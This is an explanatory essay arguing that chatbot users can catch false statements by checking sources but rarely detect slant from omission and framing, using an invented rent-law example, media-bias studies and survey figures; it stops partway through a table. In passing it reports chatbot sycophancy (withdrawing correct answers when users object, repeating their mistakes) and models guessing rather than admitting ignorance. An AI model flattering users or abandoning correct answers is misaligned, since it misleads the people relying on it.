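# Why users can check a chatbot's facts more easily than its bias, and what that means for teaching them

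## Errors, slant and what a source check tests

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites an Ipsos survey in which at least 46 percent of Americans reported using AI tools to seek information. A chatbot's answer can mislead readers by stating something false, but it can also mislead them when every statement is true, through what it selects, stresses or words favourably. Guides to AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and habits people need to use AI systems critically, tell users to check the answers they get. *Hallucination, Bias, and Misinformation*, a page from an Aalto University online course, urges readers to cross-check outputs, above all in medicine, law, research and finance. That advice suits false statements well, but it is less clear that it helps with an answer that is accurate and one-sided.

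### How a chatbot composes an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains that the model generates one word, adds it to the text so far and repeats the step until it reaches a marker that ends the answer. This procedure does not include looking up facts. After the initial training, developers adjust the model with human feedback. People label the answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers use its scores to reward or penalise the chatbot's answers in further training.

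When web search is on, the software also runs a query, fetches pages and adds passages from them to the text the model continues. The answer can then include links, which make its statements easier to check but do not ensure that they are correct. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, which in February 2025 cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact.

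A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The paper attributes much of the problem to grading. Most tests of models count only right answers, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, as in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent of the time, with nearly the same share of right answers.

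A source check compares one statement in an answer with a document that can confirm or refute it. For example, a user can find a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation by checking a library catalogue.

### Slant, omission and framing

Slant is a systematic lean towards one side in what an answer selects, stresses or words favourably. Some definitions of bias don't separate slant from error. Wang and Kantarcioglu, for instance, define a biased output as one that deviates from the truth, often in line with the views of some group. That definition covers a false stereotype but leaves out a slanted answer in which every sentence is accurate.

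Media researchers knew this problem long before chatbots. *Ideology in the News Media* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2013) compares three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that US forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis". The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54 insurgents" and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the local hospital were those of civilians. Fox and the Times gave the same number, but "at least" suggests the true toll may be higher and "as many as" suggests it may be lower. A later survey, *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), distinguishes distortion, where an outlet reports falsely or needlessly hides what it knows, from filtering, where it selects and summarises. The survey defines bias only as a relation between reports, so one report can be to the right of another,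 but calling a report unbiased makes sense only in special cases.

Omission means leaving out relevant facts or views, so that an answer is true but unrepresentative. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet lawfully. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work in nuclear weapons technology. A reader can catch the error about Liu with any encyclopedia, but will notice that the Great Firewall is missing only if they already know about it. Pan and Xu could mark both answers as inaccurate because they compared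 each one with a list of the key components of a correct reply. Such a list is a baseline, meaning the balanced account or full set of relevant facts against which someone judges slant.

Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) distinguishes two kinds. Equivalence frames state the same fact in different ways. For example, a writer can say that 90 percent of patients survive an operation or that 10 percent die. A writer can also change the unit, saying that 100 families lose their homes each day or that 36,500 do each year. (The manuscript of Brugman's entry gives the yearly total as 3,650, an error that simple arithmetic can correct.) Emphasis frames highlight different facts about the same issue. A writer on homelessness can focus on children who lose safe housing or on what shelters cost the public.

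Readers can work out the other side of an equivalence frame from the sentence alone, since 90 percent surviving means 10 percent dying. They can't do this with an emphasis frame, because a sentence about the children doesn't contain the shelter budget. Brugman notes that the choice of wording in an equivalence frame can still hint at which side the speaker is on. Even word order may carry a message. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims". The speech sounds better if the halves are swapped so that the sentence ends on the warm reception. Emphasis frames are studied more often, though, and made up about nine in ten of the frames in a review of framing experiments by Brugman and a colleague.

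### Where slant can enter

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. The great majority were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The widest gap was in the example conversations that developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88). A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the data caused the models' stances, and the study covers only models whose developers publish their data.

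Human feedback can also add slant. The people who label answers have views, and Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that training can override the preferences of a minority among them. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of this training, to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, contain assumptions that correlate with left-leaning or liberal principles. This argument is about principles and would need measurements of actual answers to support it. Governments can also pressure developers. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions far more often than foreign models did, with a much smaller gap on less sensitive topics. They caution that their comparison does not establish that the rules caused the refusals.

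A company that runs a chatbot, or an operator that builds a service on one, can also steer replies by placing instructions that the user never sees ahead of the user's question. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced racist and antisemitic material on X after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. That material was widely noticed, but an instruction to mention a policy's costs before its benefits would attract much less attention.

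When a chatbot searches the web, its answer can be slanted because the pages it retrieves are slanted or because of how it chooses among them. The closest evidence comes from social media. *Polarization by Default* (2026) tested models that select posts for a feed and found that they leaned left on Twitter/X even under a neutral prompt. The results may differ for web search.

Finally, users contribute to the slant. A leading or loaded question shapes the reply, as *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes, and many chatbots now keep a memory of earlier conversations. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) studies how bias enters through memory, using neutral exam questions that its researchers rewrote to carry a stereotype. Memory also gives a chatbot more material for sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user. According to Wang and Kantarcioglu,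 chatbots often withdraw correct answers when a user objects, and repeat the user's own mistakes. This probably comes from human feedback, because the people who rate answers sometimes prefer an agreeable one to a true one. A landlord and a tenant who ask the same chatbot the same question could therefore receive pleasant answers that lean opposite ways.

Latent bias is slant in a model's default answers that no user or operator asked for, while prompted bias follows from an instruction to favour one side. Shu and colleagues use nearly the same terms but count bias as prompted only when the user asks for it, so a developer's deliberate steering is also latent. Under either definition, a reader can't tell from an answer which kind of bias it has.

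### Political, commercial and social slant

Political slant is the best-studied kind, partly because the stakes are easy to see. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13 percent of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. Developers also study it, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out the company's working definition and a way to measure it. The trade outlet MediaPost reported that the bias OpenAI found usually took one of three forms: political opinion in the model's own voice, emotional language that amplified the user's slant, and "asymmetric coverage", where an answer stresses one side of an issue that calls for several.

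Commercial slant favours products or companies, and a model that favours no political party could still recommend one maker's dishwasher every time. MediaPost describes "brand bias", a systematic preference for certain brands that models pick up from their training data, and raises the question of what happens if the product reviews in that data are biased.

Social bias concerns groups of people. Aalto's course uses an example from Finnish, whose pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". Language models often translate it as "he" in a sentence about a doctor and "she" in a sentence about a nurse. Either translation might be right about a particular person, so a reader can see the stereotype only by comparing the two. Omissions can also introduce bias. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) looks at models that summarise care records, which may span decades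 and which no practitioner has time to read in full. A practitioner who relies on the summary has little chance of noticing if it plays down one sex's needs.

### One rent law, three answers

In an invented example, a city council caps yearly rent rises at 3 percent in older buildings. Five years later, the housing office publishes its findings. Rents in covered flats have risen 11 percent, against 27 percent in other flats. Eviction filings are down 14 percent. In the latest year, 12 percent of covered households moved, compared with 18 percent before the law. Owners have converted 1,900 covered flats into condominiums, up from 600 in the previous five years, and permits for new rental flats have dropped from 2,400 a year to 1,700.

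A resident asks a chatbot how the law has turned out. One possible answer contains a false figure:

> Since the law took effect, rents in covered flats have risen 4 percent, compared with 27 percent in other flats. Eviction filings have fallen 14 percent. Owners have converted 1,900 covered flats into condominiums, and permits for new rental flats have dropped from 2,400 a year to 1,700.

Another uses only true facts that favour the law:

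> Since the law took effect, rents in covered flats have risen only 11 percent, against 27 percent in other flats. Eviction filings have fallen by 14 percent. Tenancies are more stable, with 88 percent of covered households staying put last year, up from 82 percent.

And another uses only true facts that count against it:

> Since the law took effect, owners have converted 1,900 covered flats into condominiums, more than three times as many as in the five years before. Permits for new rental flats have dropped from 2,400 a year to 1,700. Newcomers find fewer openings because only 12 percent of covered households moved last year, down from 18 percent.

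A user who checks these answers against the housing office's report, one statement at a time, soon finds that 4 percent should be 11. Every figure in the favourable and unfavourable answers matches the report, but a resident who read only the favourable answer would probably think the law a success, and one who read only the unfavourable answer would probably think it a failure. The user also has no causal claim to check, because "since the law took effect" gives only the timing, and readers infer the cause themselves.

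Someone who relies only on source checks would reject the answer with the wrong number and keep either of the slanted ones. Yet the rejected answer is the only one that mentions both the slower rent rises and the lost flats, and it would be the fairest of the three if its number were corrected.

A user who opens the report to verify one figure will sometimes read on and see what the answer left out. The user has then gone beyond a source check and compared the answer with a baseline, which was possible only because the report happened to include the missing information. If the chatbot had linked to a landlords' leaflet that gave only the conversions and the permits, the check would have confirmed the figures without revealing the omission.

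Comparing the two slanted answers works better. It shows that the 88 percent who stayed and the 12 percent who moved are the same finding, and that each answer includes facts the other lacks. This is a comparison check, which means setting an answer beside other answers or accounts of the same matter to see what differs. It reveals differences but not which answer is fairer, and people who disagree about rent control may also disagree about which findings a fair account must include. Researchers make such comparisons on a large scale in an audit, a systematic test of a deployed chatbot with many questions, user accounts or models.

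Phan and colleagues describe covert political bias in similar terms. They write that each device is defensible on its own and that the pattern is "only detectable in aggregate". A user with only one answer has no aggregate to examine, but could get one by repeating the question, rewording it or asking elsewhere. Slant may therefore be checkable across several answers, even if it can't be checked one statement at a time.

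## The argument that slant escapes a source check

Both slanted answers about the rent law passed every source check. The argument that this is a general problem can be put in six steps:

1. A source check tests one statement at a time.
2. Slant belongs to the answer as a whole, so an answer made only of true statements can be slanted.
3. So an answer can pass a source check on every statement and still be slanted.
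4. To judge whether an answer is slanted, a reader has to compare it with a baseline.
5. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know well, so they rarely have a baseline of their own.
6. A user who has one answer and checks only its statements can therefore find its errors but not its slant.

The first three steps follow almost directly from the definitions. That users lack a baseline is an empirical claim about users, and it is false for some of them. A housing lawyer who asked about rent control would notice at once that the answer left out condominium conversions. The conclusion also doesn't cover users who compare several answers, and it assumes that a document exists for each statement and that the user opens it, which some users never do.

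### Who makes the argument

Most writers on the subject state only some of these steps. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by the legal scholar Adrian Kuenzler and the computer scientist Stefan Schmid, comes closest to stating them all. Kuenzler and Schmid use "communication bias" to mean output that systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives and can affect what users believe. They distinguish it from data bias (skewed training data), which is one possible cause, and from automation bias (people's readiness to accept what a machine tells them), which can make the effect worse. The term is wider than slant because it also covers made-up information, but they stress that the bias can occur in claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. They add that users may not notice it and that its subtlety makes it hard to evaluate objectively.

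In a December 2025 article for The Conversation, Kuenzler gives the example of an environmental activist and a business owner who ask a chatbot the same question about a new climate law. The activist may read that the law doesn't go far enough, while the owner may read that it brings regulatory burdens and compliance costs. Both criticisms can be accurate. Even if both users checked every sentence, neither would learn that the other had received a different answer.

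Kuenzler and Schmid find a similar gap in European law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy, and its rules on bias in training data concern health, safety, fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to address illegal content and risks to public debate. Kuenzler and Schmid think both laws address communication bias mostly as a by-product. Their paper reviews research and legislation and does not test whether users notice slant.

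Media researchers make the same point about newspapers. According to *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), an outlet's choice of stories can distort public opinion even when the stories are accurate and neutral in tone, because it draws attention to some issues and away from others. Crime coverage, for instance, often doesn't track official crime rates, or even moves in the opposite direction. Daniel Karell, who worked on Shu and colleagues' study of AI-written historical narratives, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that asking a chatbot for historical facts can shift opinions even when the facts are right and nobody has asked it to persuade.

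In *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, Voitl and Roth (2026) compare AI search summaries to a camera viewfinder, which leaves part of the scene out. They say that users mostly can't see this framing. They write for Project Censored, a media watchdog that advises people to avoid such summaries altogether. They also mention a small survey in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but considered chatbots "neutral". People who consider chatbots neutral have little reason to look for a baseline.

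### Six true statements and odds of 16 to 1

A small calculation shows how much the selection of evidence can sway a reader. Suppose twenty independent findings bear on whether a policy works, ten for it and ten against, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 2. A reader who starts at even odds and learns all twenty doubles the odds ten times and halves them ten times, ending back at even odds, or a probability of 50 percent.

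Now suppose a chatbot's answer reports five of the findings for the policy and one against. A reader who takes these six as a fair sample multiplies the odds by 2 five times and divides them by 2 once. That brings the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent that the policy works. All six statements pass a source check, so a reader who looks up each one also ends up at 94 percent, probably with more confidence.

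A factual error can do less damage than this. Suppose another answer reports three findings on each side but misreports one unfavourable finding as favourable. The reader counts four for and two against, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A source check on the false statement brings the reader back to 50 percent. The error misled the reader by 30 points until the check corrected it, which is less than the 44 points caused by the selection, and no source check removes any of those 44.

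The numbers depend on the assumptions. Real findings are rarely independent, and five results from the same survey should count for less than five from separate surveys. Findings also differ in strength, so an answer with one strong objection and five weak points in favour may be fairer than its count suggests. The reader's mistake is in how they interpret the six findings. Someone who knew that the chatbot would report five for and one against whatever the evidence would learn nothing from the ratio and would stay at 50 percent. To make that correction, the reader has to know how the findings were selected.

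### The unobserved population

Researchers who study news have struggled for decades with evidence that readers don't see. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) quotes a 2013 definition of media bias by Tim Groeling, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles: "a portrayal of reality that is significantly and systematically (not randomly) distorted". To show that the choice of stories is distorted in this way, a researcher has to know which stories journalists passed over. *Going beyond Fair and Balanced*, a 2008 article in Scientific American, reports that Groeling calls this the problem of the "unobserved population". Outsiders can list the stories a news programme broadcast, but seldom those it could have broadcast. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (Chen, Bruno and Roth, 2023) cites an earlier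 review by D'Alessio and Allen that called the full set of possible stories "unknowable and unidentifiable".

Groeling avoided the problem by studying a case in which the full set was known. American television networks commission their own polls on presidential approval, then decide whether to report the results on the evening news. Groeling collected both the polls and the broadcasts from January 1997 to February 2008. Scientific American reports that CBS was 35 percent less likely to air a five-point fall in Bill Clinton's approval than a rise of the same size, but 33 percent more likely to air such a fall for George W. Bush. Fox News's *Special Report* leaned the other way. It was 67 percent less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton, and 36 percent more likely to do so for Bush. The statistical significance of these results varied with the network and the model Groeling used.

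A viewer could have checked every poll CBS reported and found the figures correct. The slant was in the polls CBS didn't air, and Groeling could measure it only because he had a complete list of the polls the networks had conducted themselves.

Chatbot users are in a worse position than those viewers. Nobody keeps a list of all the facts that an answer on rent control might have mentioned. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same edition, so critics can read it and complain. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in a private conversation, so outsiders usually can't see what it said or what it left out.

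Even a complete list would not settle whether a single answer is slanted, because slant is a systematic lean and any short selection can come out lopsided by chance. Six findings picked at random from the twenty would favour one side by five to one or more about one time in seven. One lopsided answer is therefore weak evidence of slant. Three in a row that favoured the policy this strongly would be much better evidence, since chance would produce them only about once in 3,000 tries.

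*Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (2023) makes this point about the press. Its researchers followed Italian news on vaccines from 2016 to 2021, because an outlet's preference for certain kinds of events shows only in a lot of coverage over a long time. Judging from less can mislead, as in an episode described in the Columbia Journalism Review. On the day prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, people on Twitter shared a screenshot of Fox News covering a cheeseburger emoji while its rivals covered the charges. A database of on-screen captions later showed that Fox had covered the charges just after 8 a.m., as the others had, and had spent only a few minutes on the emoji. Fox did run more on other subjects in that hour, but no one could tell how much more from a screenshot.

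### Whether a sceptical reader can do without a baseline

Economists have asked when readers can protect themselves from sources that are truthful but selective. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a 1985 working paper published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1986, Milgrom and Roberts study people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. They find that a single interested source may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which matters are relevant and knows what the source wants.

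Suppose that a lobbyist for the policy can leave out some of the twenty findings but can't lie about them. The reader knows how many findings there are and which side the lobbyist is on, and so counts every missing finding as unfavourable. If the lobbyist shows five findings for the policy and one against, the reader assumes that the other fourteen are also against it. That makes five for and fifteen against, or odds of 1 to 1,024. The lobbyist does better by showing all ten favourable findings. The reader then counts the ten missing ones as unfavourable and arrives at even odds, which is correct, without having seen any of the unfavourable findings.

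A chatbot user can seldom reason this way, because the user doesn't know whether there are twenty findings or eight, or which way the answer leans. A juror knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, but a chatbot with a latent bias declares no interest, and sycophancy can change the lean from one user to the next. A missing finding might therefore favour either side. Chatbots also leave things out simply to keep answers short, so a reader who assumed the worst about every omission would have to reject nearly every short answer.

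Kuenzler and Schmid rely heavily on competition between AI companies, combined with more control for users. They argue that competition can reduce communication bias when several models are about equally accurate but lean in different directions. Milgrom and Roberts, however, find that competition between sources does not generally bring out all the relevant information when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It helps such a person more when the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. Chatbots may not meet that condition, since Kuenzler and Schmid themselves report that most existing models appear to have liberal dispositions and to be centred on the United States. A resident who asks a second chatbot about the rent law could get the same omissions again, and might learn more from one leaflet by a landlords' association and another by a tenants' union.

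In the other model, from *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) assume that readers can't tell directly how good a news source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. This is reasonable, as an invented example shows. A reader thinks it 80 percent likely that the rent law worked. A news outlet is either an expert that is always right or a guesser that tosses a coin, and the reader thinks these equally likely. The reader therefore expects an expert to report success with 80 percent probability and a guesser with 50 percent. If the outlet reports success, the reader's belief that it is an expert rises from 50 to 62 percent. If it reports failure, that belief falls to 29 percent. An outlet that wants to be trusted therefore has a motive to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs, even if it knows those beliefs are wrong.

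Slanting becomes risky when the reader later gets independent evidence of the truth. If it becomes clear that the law failed, the reader can infer that an outlet that reported failure has a 67 percent chance of being an expert, and that one that reported success is certainly a guesser. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model therefore predicts less bias where readers receive such evidence.

Chatbot users sometimes receive such evidence. Someone who asks how to fix a tap will soon know whether the advice worked. But a resident who asks about rent control won't learn from any later event that the answer left out the condominium conversions. If the answer is accurate, later events won't contradict it either, so the chatbot's reputation would survive. Human feedback may make this worse, because the people who rate answers for training usually do so as soon as they read them, before any independent evidence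 comes in. In the model, that is when a source gains most from agreeing with the reader.

### Enke's experiment on missing information

Both models assume readers who reason well about what they haven't seen. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do so when it is fairly easy. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and Enke paid participants according to how accurately they estimated the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that every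 missing number was below 100, and so 70 on average.

In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Including the two missing numbers, at 70 each, lowers the average to 110. Enke gave a control group the same information but displayed a 70 on their screens for each missing number. Their median estimate was 110, compared with 120 in the group that had to work out the missing numbers themselves.

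Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means fully allowing for the missing numbers and 1 means only averaging the visible ones. Over eight tasks, the 74 participants with selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, depending on the statistical method. The estimates of those with selected numbers were worth €6.33 on average, against €10.32 in the control group. In the main version and two variants, 60 percent of participants were best described as either correcting fully or not correcting at all. Participants in one of those variants first completed six tasks and learned the right answers, but this did not reduce neglect.

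People may make such mistakes because they find the correction too hard or because the missing numbers don't come to mind. Several further tests point mostly to the second explanation. When the program picked the visible numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, many participants still averaged what they saw and ignored the rest. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to add up but left the missing ones just as easy to infer, participants neglected the missing numbers more. A simple on-screen prompt to remember the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half.

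Other experiments support the main result. Jin (2015) tested disclosure theory in a two-person game in which one player could reveal or withhold information. These players revealed favourable information and tended to withhold the rest, and the receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game in which players could learn from other people's outcomes.

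None of these experiments involved chatbots, and a reader with firm political views may be more suspicious of a chatbot's answer than a participant is of a list of numbers. But Enke's participants had an advantage over chatbot users. They knew that numbers were missing, how many there were and why the program had left them out. That knowledge also made the on-screen prompt useful. A chatbot user who remembers that something may be missing still doesn't know what it is or which side it would help.

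### From checking a citation to weighing values

Users can check an answer in several ways, and the work increases as they move from checking its statements to checking its balance. The table applies five checks to the rent law answers.

| Check | What the user needs | In the rent law case | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited source exists | A search or a working link | The housing office did publish a report | The report may not contain the claim |
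| The source says what the answer claims | The right page of the source | The report gives a rise of 11 percent, so "4 percent" is false | The answer may have picked only the claims that suit one side |
| The answer represents the source | The whole source | The report also covers conversions and building permits | The source may itself be one-sided |
| The source represents the evidence | Other sources, and some idea of what evidence exists | Other research on the law may reach different results | People may agree on the evidence and weigh it differently |
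| The weighing of values is fair | A shared standard, which may not exist | Stable homes for tenants set against fewer new flats | No document can settle it |

The first two rows are source checks, which a working link can make quick. They catch the invented citation and the wrong number. The user would find most of the slant in the rent law answers in the third row, by reading the whole report. This kind of slant can appear in everyday uses. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a 2026 study in which chatbots' summaries of product reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, and people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading the summary than after reading the original. Reading the originals would have revealed the difference, but people ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

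The fourth row illustrates Groeling's problem of the unobserved population. No single document lists all the evidence on rent control, so a user who has found three more studies can't be sure there are no others. In the last row, even a complete list would not help, because two residents could agree on every figure in the housing office's report and still disagree about whether an answer should begin with the tenants who stayed or the flats that were never built.

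### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A critic can object that the table shows a gradual rise in effort, with no sharp line between facts and slant. Source checks also require judgement. To confirm that rents "have risen 11 percent", a user has to know which flats and which years the figure covers. Some false statements are very hard to check. "No study has found that rent caps reduce construction" is a claim of fact, but a user would have to search the whole literature to confirm it. And some slant takes seconds to spot, as when an answer calls one side "experts" and the other "lobbyists".

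Much of this is right, and it means that the contrast between checkable facts and uncheckable slant is too simple. But checking for slant still differs from checking facts in what the user must look for. In an ordinary source check, the answer supplies the search terms. A user who reads "Evictions fell 14 percent" knows what to look up, and one good document can settle it. If an answer leaves out the condominium conversions, no word in it would lead a user to them. The sentence about "no study" is hard to check because, like a judgement of slant, it makes a claim about everything else that exists. One study with the opposite result would still refute it, whereas an answer that just doesn't mention the opposing studies makes no such claim to refute.

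So the argument is stronger for omission and emphasis than for loaded wording, which readers can spot in the text if they know what to look for.

### Omissions that are easy to find

A more practical objection to the claim that users lack a baseline is that a good one sometimes exists and is easy to get. Myers and Caniglia (2004) checked a list of civil disorders in American cities against coverage in The New York Times and The Washington Post. Together, the two newspapers had reported fewer than half. Whether they reported a disorder depended on its intensity, its distance, the size of the city and even the day of the week. When the researchers repeated earlier studies using only the disorders that the newspapers had reported, some results changed substantially.

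*Assumed Transmission in Political Science* uses the number of American combatants killed in five major conflicts in the same way. Mentions of war deaths in The New York Times were unrelated to how many Americans had recently died. They were more common in reports of combat operations and less common when a war was going well. Anyone with the casualty figures could have noticed that pattern.

Chatbot users can often find something similar. An encyclopedia article on internet censorship in China mentions the Great Firewall, and the housing office's report lists the effects of the rent law. On well-documented subjects, a user who knows where to look can find a serious omission in a few minutes. A search engine or a second chatbot makes this easier.

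But in each of these cases somebody had already compiled the list. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research on selection concentrated on events such as political protests, because researchers could reasonably estimate what a full account of them would contain, and that its findings don't carry over well to other subjects. Even a good comparison may leave the user unsure. Chen and colleagues point out that one outlet may omit something another mentions simply because it publishes less. The objection therefore limits the argument to subjects where no good list exists or where the user doesn't know of one. Those subjects include many of the political and commercial questions on which slant matters most, because people disagree about what belongs on the list.

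### Whether neutrality can be defined

The deepest objection is that if people can't agree on what a neutral account would look like, calling an answer biased may only mean disagreeing with it. Surveys about the news give this some support. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a 2018 poll in which 22 percent of respondents thought the BBC had a left-wing bias and 18 percent a right-wing one. Among respondents who described themselves as left-wing, 41 percent saw a right-wing bias and 9 percent a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50 percent saw a left-wing bias and 14 percent a right-wing one. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) describes a more general pattern, the hostile media phenomenon, in which members of opposing groups each rate the same article as biased against them.

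Researchers don't agree on how to measure slant either. The political scientist Tim Groseclose and the economist Jeffrey Milyo placed 20 major news outlets on a scale with members of Congress by comparing which think tanks and policy groups they cited. Scientific American reports that most of the outlets fell to the left of the average legislator. *Remarks on Groseclose’s Left Turn*, a response to a later book by Groseclose, objects that such a measure compares the media with the "center of American political views". By that definition, an outlet could report accurately and still count as biased because its audience believed something else.

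Gelman (2011), in *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias*, prefers more direct measures, such as counting the guests from each party or the use of loaded terms like "death tax" instead of "estate tax". But counts have problems too. In 2008, when many people thought journalists were going easier on Barack Obama than on John McCain, a research centre found that 72 percent of statements about Obama in television news were negative, compared with 57 percent of those about McCain. The popular impression was therefore unreliable, but the coverage wasn't necessarily unfair to Obama, who may have had a bad few weeks. Different counts can also conflict. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that an outlet might quote more Republicans while citing more liberal talking points.

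Kuenzler accepts part of the objection. He writes that "true neutrality is often unattainable" and that attempts to regulate bias often exchange one kind for another. This makes it harder to argue that users should learn to detect bias, because they would need to know what to measure it against.

There are three possible replies, none of which requires an agreed neutral point. One is to compare accounts only with each other, as Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone do. A user can then call one of the rent law answers more favourable than the other without saying what a neutral answer would be.

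Another reply is that users can check whether a source treats similar cases alike. Groeling's study of approval polls did this without having to settle how much coverage a president deserves. If a network reported falls more often than rises because bad news attracts viewers, it would do so for both Clinton and Bush. But CBS's preference between reporting rises and falls reversed when the president's party changed, and Fox's reversed in the opposite direction. A user can try the same check with a chatbot by asking for the main criticisms of one party's housing policy and then of the other's. The method assumes that the two cases are alike, which partisans will sometimes dispute. To do so, they have to name a relevant difference, which is a more specific claim than a charge of bias.

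The remaining reply is to choose how to measure bias before looking at the results. Groeling told the Columbia Journalism Review that measures of bias would be more credible if people agreed in advance on what to count and then combined several measures. Two residents who disagree about whether the rent law is good could still agree that any fair answer should cover rents, evictions, conversions and new construction, and then check whether a chatbot's answer does.

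These replies work for omissions and unequal treatment, but they don't settle how much weight to give stable tenancies against new flats. Where an answer's lean comes only from that weighing, "biased" may mean little more than "I would have weighed it differently". A user can then ask for the values on each side and see which ones the answer prioritises.

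## Whether people check the facts they could check

In the argument so far, a false statement is the easy case because users could find a document that refutes it. Surveys and usage records give some idea of whether they actually look. A mistake by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact in 2025 shows that even people who check a plain fact can get it wrong.

### How many people ask chatbots about news and politics

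In August 2026, 15 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that another 20 percent did so rarely and 65 percent never, and that only 1 percent preferred chatbots to other news sources. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, cites a Korean news outlet's account of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. According to that account, about 10 percent of people worldwide get news from chatbots every week, and 14 percent do in South Korea, twice the share of a year earlier.

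These figures leave out people who read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In the same Pew survey, 77 percent of adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and another 9 percent weren't sure how often they did. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45 to 59 percent in a year. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, notes that summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

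The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports two estimates of how many people used chatbots for political information, based on different survey questions. In one, 9 percent of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks. In the other, 32 percent of chatbot users said they had used chatbots to research politics or current affairs before the election, which the researchers convert to 13 percent of eligible voters.

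### Why American estimates run from 8 to 44 percent

Estimates for the United States in 2026 differ much more. The lowest is Pew's, in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), published shortly before the midterm elections. The highest is in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, in the newsletter Anchor Change, reports a poll with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports another.

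| Survey | Respondents | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 5,273 adults, October | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Anchor Change | Voters, May | Ever using AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 registered voters, May | Being very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
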